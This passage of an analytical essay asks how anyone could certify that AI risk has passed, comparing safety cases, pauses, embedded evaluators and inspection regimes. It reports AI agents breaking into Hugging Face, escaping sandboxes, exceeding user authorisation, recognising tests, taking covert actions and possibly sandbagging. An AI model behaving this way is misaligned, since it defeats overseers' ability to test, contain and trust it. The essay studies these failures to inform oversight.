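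A declaration of existential security would therefore be a forecast. Suppose people wanted to spend 10,000 years in reflection with a total existential risk of 1%. The risk could average no more than about one in a million a year. By the rule of three, showing this from the record alone would take about three million years without a catastrophe, so any realistic declaration would have to rest on an understanding of why the risk was low.

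### Could the reflection ever begin?

If the long reflection has to wait for existential security, and nobody can establish that humanity has reached it, the reflection may never begin. Nobody seems to have published this exact objection, but critics have made related ones. One is that removing nearly all existential risk would itself require major decisions. Governments might have to adopt far more intrusive policing, for example, or build a powerful AI system with fixed aims. Either could settle much of the future before anyone had reflected on it.

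The economist Robin Hanson objects to the long reflection itself. In excerpts reproduced in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that many small local choices often add up to changes that nobody could practically reverse. He thinks preventing this for centuries would take much stronger global coordination than preventing a few particular risks such as nuclear war. If he is right, even a correct declaration of security would not be enough to start the reflection.

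A commenter on the same post defends the idea with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that reducing existential risk by a couple of percentage points would be worth a delay of millennia. On this view, a late declaration does little harm compared with a premature one. The commenter admits that humanity may never be able to coordinate such a wait.

Another, simpler reply is that people can study what is valuable while the risk is still high, and only irreversible actions have to wait for a declaration. This greatly weakens the objection for projects such as settling other planets. It is less convincing for AI, because a long halt could also delay medicines for people who are ill now.

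### Four things a certifier could certify

The word "safe" can apply to one AI model, one developer, one kind of risk or the whole world.

A finding about an AI model applies only to one version in a stated use. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, made a negative finding in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it reported its own actions honestly, and it sometimes did more than users had authorised.

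A finding about a developer also has to cover models the public never sees and how staff use them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an early attempt. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The break-in shows how quickly such a finding can become out of date, though it does not show that METR was wrong about March.

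OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides AI risks into categories. OpenAI had mature tests for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself, but was still developing tests for other risks, including models that undermine safeguards or deliberately underperform. A certifier using that framework could have cleared a model on chemical weapons without learning whether the model was hiding its abilities.

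Certifying that the whole world is secure is much harder than certifying any of these, and it takes more than finding that individual models are safe. Suppose certifiers are 99% confident that each of 50 models is safe, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of the 50 is unsafe is $1-0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. The certifiers would also have to account for models that nobody had submitted. Astronomers can estimate how many asteroids they have missed from how often they see known ones again, but a survey could not estimate the number of hidden models this way, because their developers would be trying to avoid detection.

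Declaring existential security would require still more, because the declaration would also have to cover future models. OpenAI's leaders argue that humans may be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it is vastly beyond their understanding. If so, a certifier could find every existing system aligned and still be unable to declare the world secure.

### Why the earlier methods transfer badly

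The 42-day rule for Ebola depends on a known incubation period, and AI has none. A model may behave well until it gets a longer task or a tool that its testers never gave it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model for long tasks exposed failures that earlier tests had missed. Running the same tests for another month would probably not have revealed them.

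A clean record for one AI model is only weak evidence about the next. Developers replace their models every few months, whereas an asteroid stays on its orbit while astronomers measure it. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, and the newer model was worse in some respects. The IAEA renews its conclusions about countries every year, but a developer can release several models in that time.

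Hidden copies of trained models are another problem. Nuclear accounting can detect theft because stolen uranium is missing from the plant. Copying a model file leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Inspectors would do better to count the specialised chips needed to train large models, although running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training one.

The most unusual difficulty is that a model may recognise a test and behave better because of it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models recognise tests by showing them 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asking how likely each was to be a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, which means it had an 83% chance of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen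 real case. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92.

Recognising a test also affects how a model behaves. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert rule-breaking. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model more often reasoned that it was being tested, and further experiments indicated that this reasoning made covert actions less likely. Part of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use. Newer models may well be better at recognising tests.

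Tests that a model recognises are like the places that nobody could search for smallpox. Suppose a model is as likely to be misaligned as not, and a misaligned one has an even chance of recognising every test and behaving well in it. However many tests it passes, the probability that it is misaligned never falls below

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

AI testers have some advantages over earlier certifiers. They can run the same model thousands of times from the same starting point, read its written reasoning and examine its internal activity. OpenAI's monitoring system checks that activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Surveillance inside one company could therefore be much more sensitive than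 a house-to-house search for smallpox, but it would not detect a copy of the model running elsewhere.

### How AI alarms ended in 2026

Several companies stopped work for safety reasons in 2026. Each decided for itself when to start again.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a grader rewards good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause followed the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that GPT-6 Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". This was a loose condition, because "more evidence" has no threshold. The company later said in *Path to Astra* that it had restarted the run on 28 August.

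The next alarm came in September, when a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet and query a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models but has since ended the pause. Reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

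To test its repairs, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, got out of their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and tightened its network. It then reported no route to the internet "that agents could trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors.

This criterion still allows escape routes that are difficult to use, and easy ones that the monitors would detect. That may be reasonable if the monitors work and staff can stop a model quickly. The search also depended on OpenAI's own models looking for weaknesses as hard as they could. An agent that deliberately underperformed would have made the defences look stronger than they were, though nobody has reported this happening.

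There is no sign that anyone outside OpenAI checked the restart. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) mentions only the company's own tests. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened, so outsiders had no chance to object beforehand. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had published findings from a separate review done earlier in the year. One flaw they found could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The flaw was in the kind of monitoring the restart depended on, though the review does not show that OpenAI restarted too early.

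Some restrictions outlasted the pause, much as WHO kept its mpox advice in place after ending the emergency. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the responsible approach is to train frontier models (the most capable ones) without live internet access.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acted similarly. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted hacking tests by outside groups and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It then resumed part of the work on its own judgement. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it later delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and described the decision as unrelated to any incident. Outsiders who know only the length of a delay cannot tell what the company needed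 to establish before it could proceed.

OpenAI has promised to slow or stop whenever it finds that continuing would pose "an unacceptable safety risk". The company therefore decides both when there is a danger and when it has passed. It also bears much of the burden of waiting. Experts told Fortune that the computing costs of investigating the July break-in alone were probably between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers, and OpenAI says the September pause had "a real competitive cost".

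Most of the harm from restarting too early could fall on people other than the developer. If the harm is 999 times the loss from waiting, the decision rule for ending an emergency requires the probability of danger to be below 0.1%. A developer that counts only a hundredth of the harm would restart once the probability fell below about 9%. OpenAI did stop, at some expense, so it was evidently weighing more than its immediate costs, but outsiders can't tell what probability it considered low enough to restart.

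### Safety cases

The nearest thing to an end criterion for one AI system is a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers already write safety cases in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate over using them for frontier AI as "nascent". An earlier proposal, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

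A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, which can't proceed until it has argued that its system is safe enough. By contrast, someone who wants WHO to declare an emergency has to show that there is one.

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers prepare such documents before frontier reinforcement learning. Its guidelines cover three kinds of protection:

- **Alignment:** Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating. They should also track how often models recognise tests, and block a run if the rate passes a set limit.
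- **Containment:** They should isolate models and have other models attack the defences.
- **Monitoring:** They should keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. A run should pause automatically if staff do not acknowledge a serious alert in time.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. Managers would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. These reviews of the safety case could catch errors, but everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the run to go ahead.

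OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because new capabilities emerge in complex ways at each level. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover how the models are used after training.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the proposal but doubted that following all of it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worried about relying on a list of risks, and a dangerous system could presumably find a way to cause harm that nobody had listed. He wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes as well. He also wanted an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. That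 is a good suggestion, because a failed escape attempt is evidence about the model even when it does no damage.

By 18 November OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had already introduced. The process requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. An internal advisory group "may" review the decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

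Four claims that Apollo Research is assessing at OpenAI, to complement the company's safety cases, show how such an argument can fit together. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them in full. In short, they are that:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
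4. Any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The second claim is weak evidence if models recognise the tests. The value of the third, a clean record, depends on whether monitors would have noticed an attempt, and that depends largely on the fourth. If models can subvert their developers without revealing it in their reasoning, the other claims lose much of their support. The first claim is a partial exception, because assessors can examine the training data directly.

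### Conditions for ending a halt

People who want governments or companies to stop AI development have to say when it could start again. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asked laboratories in an open letter to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 called instead for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build it "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in".

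In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, published a draft treaty. It would prevent "premature" superintelligence by limiting the computing power used to train AI, restricting dangerous research and tracking AI chips. A coalition led by the United States and China would keep the limits in place until development could proceed without catastrophic risks.

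In September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its safeguards.

OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, came on 30 November. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, suggest a series of capability thresholds, each of which developers could pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards.

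| Proposal | What stops | When it could restart | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training of systems beyond GPT-4 | After at least six months | Outside experts would audit new safety rules |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Not specified |
| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | Large training runs and dangerous research | When development no longer carries catastrophic risks | Presumably the member governments |
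| Florida's request, 2026 | Development of ChatGPT | When a third party has approved the safeguards | The third party and the court |
| OpenAI's thresholds, 2026 | Progress beyond each threshold | When developers have shown sufficient safeguards | Not specified |

The 2023 letter's six-month minimum was the easiest of these conditions to check, but six months can pass without anybody learning how to make AI safe. The *Statement on Superintelligence* sets two separate conditions for lifting its ban, scientific consensus on safety and public support. Polls or votes could measure public support. Scientific consensus is harder to measure, since somebody has to choose whose opinions count and how many dissenters would keep the ban in place.

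OpenAI's proposal is more specific about measurement. It would set thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the actual next token probability $p_i$ at each of $N$ positions, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

At the first threshold, developers would have to show that they could still monitor the model reliably. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wanted developers to agree in advance which improvements in monitoring each threshold required.

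InfoCom reports several problems that Pachocki acknowledges. Laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity scores, and the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. More importantly, perplexity only indicates when a developer has reached a threshold, not whether the safeguards are good enough to go past it. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

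Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would track chips and check how their owners used them, which could give rival governments good reason to believe that the others were complying with the halt. But the governments would learn very little from these inspections about whether anyone knew how to build superintelligence safely. To lift the halt, they would need a separate finding that someone did, and they would need it before anyone built a superintelligence, because a mistake might be impossible to reverse.

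## Which bodies could make that declaration

Anyone who ended a halt on AI development, or declared the world secure against dangerous AI, would need other people to believe them. No organisation has that job today, though several do parts of it. The earlier cases suggest six tests for judging them:

- **Access:** Can the body examine the evidence itself, including places that the people under examination haven't mentioned? IAEA inspectors could in South Africa.
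- **Technical method:** Would its search find the danger if it were there?
- **Independence:** Does anyone on it gain from a particular answer? Uganda's health ministry wanted tourists and investors back when it declared Ebola over.
- **Legal mandate:** Has a law or treaty given it the job, and does anything follow from its finding?
- **Acceptance by rivals:** Would governments that distrust each other both believe it, as Washington and Moscow believed the smallpox certificate?
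- **Power to reopen:** Can it withdraw or replace its finding? WHO declared a second mpox emergency fifteen months after it ended the first.

The tests partly conflict. The easiest way for a body to get deep access to a company is to work for it, which makes the body less independent. A mandate from one government makes a body less acceptable to that government's rivals.

### Government institutes and regulators

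Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) probably has as much experience of testing frontier models as any public body. It is part of the government's science and technology department and has no legal power to demand a model, so developers decide what it sees. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test the final configuration. It lacked the necessary access, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

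The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. In October 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* still listed formal authorisation of CAISI as something Congress might legislate. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CAISI's published tasks include protecting American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. In 2025 it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them behind American ones in performance, cost and security. That finding may well have been accurate, but the Chinese government has no more reason to rely on it than the American government would have to rely on a Chinese evaluation of Claude.

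The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest legal mandate. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand documents, test general-purpose models itself or through outside experts, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers took effect in August 2026, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts military uses and generally doesn't cover a model that a company never puts on the European market. As a product law, it is weakest during internal testing, which is when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

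The Act also has no procedure for declaring that a danger has passed. The Office can act against a model that worries it, but if the Office does nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it checked the model and found no problem or never checked.

American state law covers less. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but as passed it did not require them to hire an outside auditor. An auditor under a stricter law, in Illinois or any other state, could check whether a company follows its own framework. That finding would be useful for the one company, but it would not cover developers outside the state's jurisdiction.

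Courts may turn out to matter more. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can contest these allegations. If California won, a judge could appoint a monitor whom the company had not chosen and could not dismiss.

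### Two scientific panels

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a summit Britain held in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and about a hundred experts contribute. They review published research but don't test models or recommend policies. Yearly publication proved too slow, so Bengio and his colleagues published an early update in October 2025. That is a good sign for the sixth test, since the writers can change their assessment without retracting a certificate.

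The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its mandate is to advance scientific understanding of AI and inform UN deliberations, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. That mandate gives it no power to inspect companies. The Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. US opposition is a serious weakness in a certifier of AI, since many of the leading developers are American.

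The panel has already come close to refusing a certificate. When it released its preliminary report in July, Bengio, one of its two chairs, said that "science currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In a September brief on the Hugging Face incident, the panel found that network isolation, handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring and response had all failed at once, Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* reports. Qinghua Lu, a member, called for "system-level assurance" that would cover both a model and everything around it, which is close to what a safety case for a developer would need.

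The panel risks little by making these statements, because nobody's legal powers depend on them. A positive finding would attract more scrutiny of the members, who include an executive at Google DeepMind. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reports that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses. The panel has members from industry partly because many people who understand frontier AI have worked for the companies that build it. A panel without them might be independent but unable to judge the evidence.

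Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes another tension in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Bengio also leads both reviews, which draw on much the same literature, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

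### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees can talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

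Anthropic set out four conditions for a good evaluator: expertise, independence, access and freedom to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) specifies that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The four conditions overlap with the first three of the six tests but omit a legal mandate. Anthropic's own comparison with resident bank examiners fails on this point, because examiners work for a regulator and the bank can't ask them to leave. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* notes that AI companies choose their own reviewers.

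METR is fairly independent. Its *Featured Research* states that it accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it access and free use of their models. In August, METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments. Its earlier reviews depended heavily on the companies' honesty. For the first, in 2025, METR received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's risk report, other internal documents and written answers, and it interviewed key employees. A developer could have selected those materials to mislead METR. It is harder to mislead someone who works in the building and can search the internal systems.

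Such access also makes the evaluator worth attacking. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom or less independence. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs the company's approval before it publishes. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. That seems right, because even if Accenture is honest about Claude, a reader of a favourable finding would have to take that on trust.

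OpenAI's scheme, which it announced on 16 November, is narrower. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. The company signed agreements with four groups:

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI approves in advance which staff it can speak to freely |
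| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A second assessment, of monitoring, depends on further agreement |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that they also can't read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.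 Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is much harsher, though the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

The rules about employees are the most worrying part. If someone who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say if OpenAI declines to confirm something. India's smallpox campaign, by contrast, used rewards to encourage junior staff to bypass their superiors. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said its arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They may have a grievance, but they know the company from the inside.

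The assessors also have a problem with their methods that more access won't solve. METR and Redwood Research had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, in which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They had to hand much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. If future evaluators depend on AI to read the evidence, the models they use could share errors with the models they are examining.

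At their best, such evaluators can support a finding about one company over a specific period. METR's risk report for February and March 2026 gave its assessment window at the top and said that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A global declaration would need similar findings for every serious developer, including those that would never invite METR in.

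### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of controls and audits. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that "independent auditors" are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. This is narrower than assessing whether the systems are safe, since designers can intend something dangerous.

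The accord appears to have no legal force. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, so for now the same people may be serving as both the accord's auditors and the embedded evaluators.

Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its stated task is to keep America leading the world in the technology. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff and is due to produce a report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the beginning of February 2027. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found no indication of what authority the Force will have or whether it will help enforce the accord.

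The Force could easily make a declaration, but few people outside the administration would have reason to believe it. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", and an all-clear from officials who report to him would resemble his 2018 tweet about North Korea. The Force might still coordinate something useful. Clayton has pointed to finance, where regulators worked out risk models with the industry. Another member of the Force chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which does have legal powers over companies.

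Trump has also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This creates a small problem for any end criterion, because several proposals would halt work on superintelligence until it is safe, and American officials can no longer easily say in government language that superintelligence has not yet arrived.

### Washington and Beijing

Only the American–Chinese dialogue includes both main rivals from the start. The two governments agreed to it in September 2026, and the White House said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The two governments had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious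 incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Governments can use an incident channel to report that something has gone wrong, but a lack of reports proves very little. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. A week after Bessent's speech, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

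In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggests this may already be close to the most the two countries can agree to. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, so neither side wants to show the other how its best models work. An exchange of testing methods could still matter later, because two governments that test models in the same way would find it easier to compare results, even if each ran the tests at home.

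### What inspectors of computing could see

Governments that agreed to limit AI would want to check on each other. Most proposals begin with chips, because only a few factories make the most advanced processors and large training runs use a great deal of electricity. The number of operations in a run is

$$C = n \times r \times u \times t,$$

where $n$ is the number of chips, $r$ is each chip's top speed, $u$ is the share of that speed that training achieves, and $t$ is the time. Suppose a treaty bans runs above $10^{26}$ operations. With chips that manage $10^{15}$ operations a second and 40% utilisation, a run of that size takes about 32,000 chips for 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they draw about 45 megawatts. A satellite or an electricity company would probably notice.

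A cheat could spread the same run over a year and ten sites. Each site would then need about 800 chips and a little over one megawatt, like many ordinary data centres. Training across distant sites is slower and more awkward, but perhaps not enough to prevent cheating. The limit would also become outdated. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, after four years a run with about 400 chips for 90 days could produce the same ability as the banned run.

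Inspectors could check declared chips by sampling. If an owner has secretly moved a share $m$ of them, the chance that $n$ random checks find at least one missing chip is about $1-(1-m)^n$. With 1% missing, 300 checks give a 95% chance. But sampling covers only declared chips, so it would miss smuggled chips and any that the owner bought before the register began. This is the completeness problem that defeated inspectors in Syria.

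Checking what a data centre has trained is harder. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a method with three steps:

1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) in its memory.
2. The developer gives inspectors a record of the training run, including the data, the code and saved versions of the model.
3. Inspectors repeat short stretches of the training, and check that the results match the saved versions and that the saved versions match the fingerprints.

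A hidden training run would leave the developer with fingerprints that no declared run could explain. But the method needs chips that their owners can't tamper with, and a secure place where inspectors can handle valuable data and code. Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to tell training from ordinary use, because chips spend much of their time generating text in both.

These checks could give rivals good evidence that nobody is secretly carrying out a very large run. They would not detect small runs, improvements in method or stolen models, and could not show that a permitted model is aligned.

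### Three designs and an emergency platform

On 21 September 2026, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human control. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, noted their call to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The obvious model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). An AI agency modeled on it would have permanent staff, a treaty right to inspect, and a board that could refer a state to the Security Council, and it could renew its conclusions each year, as the IAEA does.

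The nuclear bargain is a poor model for AI in one respect. The IAEA concentrates on countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agency that did the same would inspect almost every country except the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. Those two would have to accept inspections of a kind they have never accepted for their warheads, and they could veto the agency's complaints in the Security Council. The IAEA also took decades to acquire its present methods, since it opened in 1957 and had no Additional Protocol until 1997.

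A commission on the smallpox model would be quicker to set up, because it would need an invitation rather than a right of entry. Countries without frontier developers could nominate the members, since they would share the danger if the commission was wrong and gain little if it cleared a company. Members would choose which training runs, incidents and employees to examine. They could give conditional verdicts, as the smallpox commissions did.

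Unlike the smallpox commissions, an AI commission would first have to agree on what would count as the end of the threat, and its members would probably argue about that for a long time. It would also have to be permanent, because developers would keep releasing new models. Governments invited the smallpox commissions because they wanted the certificate, but a company that could already sell its models without one would have less reason to invite a commission unless customers, insurers or regulators began to ask for a certificate.

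Rival states could also inspect each other. Argentina and Brazil both had secretive nuclear programmes until the 1980s. In 1991 they set up a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. Each side has good reason to search carefully and doesn't have to trust the other's account of itself. The IAEA also inspects both countries.

By 1991, though, Argentina and Brazil had largely stopped competing, while the United States and China are competing harder than ever. A visiting engineer who learned how a rival trains its models could remember the idea and take it home, which is much harder with a centrifuge. The two governments might also both want a false all-clear if it let them continue. Nominees from other countries would help guard against that.

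Guterres has separately proposed an Emergency Platform to coordinate the response to a global shock. Under his 2023 outline, the Secretary-General would convene governments, UN agencies, companies and others for a set period and could extend it if necessary, but the platform would not become a permanent institution. The outline's list of example shocks does not name AI, but it includes a major disruption in cyberspace and unforeseen events, so an AI disaster could qualify. Member states did not create the platform when they adopted the Pact for the Future in September 2024, but they asked for further work on how the UN responds to such shocks.

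The time limit protects states from an emergency that never ends. But it would end the coordination whether or not the danger had passed. People could easily mistake the platform's closing date for an all-clear, as many did when WHO ended the COVID-19 emergency, and the proposal has no certifier to correct them.

### Certificates that expire

Perhaps no body should issue a final certificate for AI. On this view, certifiers should publish partial findings with expiry dates, each about particular models, companies or limits, and renew them only after looking again. Developers keep changing their systems, so findings go out of date quickly. Withdrawing a final certificate would also embarrass the people who issued it, so they would be tempted to explain away bad news.

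Renewal could help because a single certificate becomes less reliable every year. Suppose the world is safe at the start, and each year there is a 5% chance that a lasting hidden danger appears. After ten years, the chance that the certificate is wrong is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

Now suppose a certifier looks again each year and finds an existing danger with probability $s$. Let $u$ be the chance that a danger remains after a clean review. Before the next review, the chance has risen to $x = u + 0.05(1-u)$. If that review is also clean, the chance falls to

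$$u' = \frac{x(1-s)}{1-xs}.$$

After many clean reviews, $u$ settles at about 1.3% if $s$ is 80%, but at about 21% if $s$ is 20%, so renewal helps much more when the search is sensitive. If models recognise the tests, $s$ could be low, and it could fall each year as the models improve. The reviews also can't be independent if they all leave out the same laboratories.

The main objection to renewable findings is that no one could ever move on. Humanity would always be waiting for the next review, so Ord's long reflection would never begin. Developers under a halt could never permanently meet the standard, however much work they did, so some would stop cooperating. Others might treat the yearly review as a formality, as happened with renewals of the American COVID-19 emergency.

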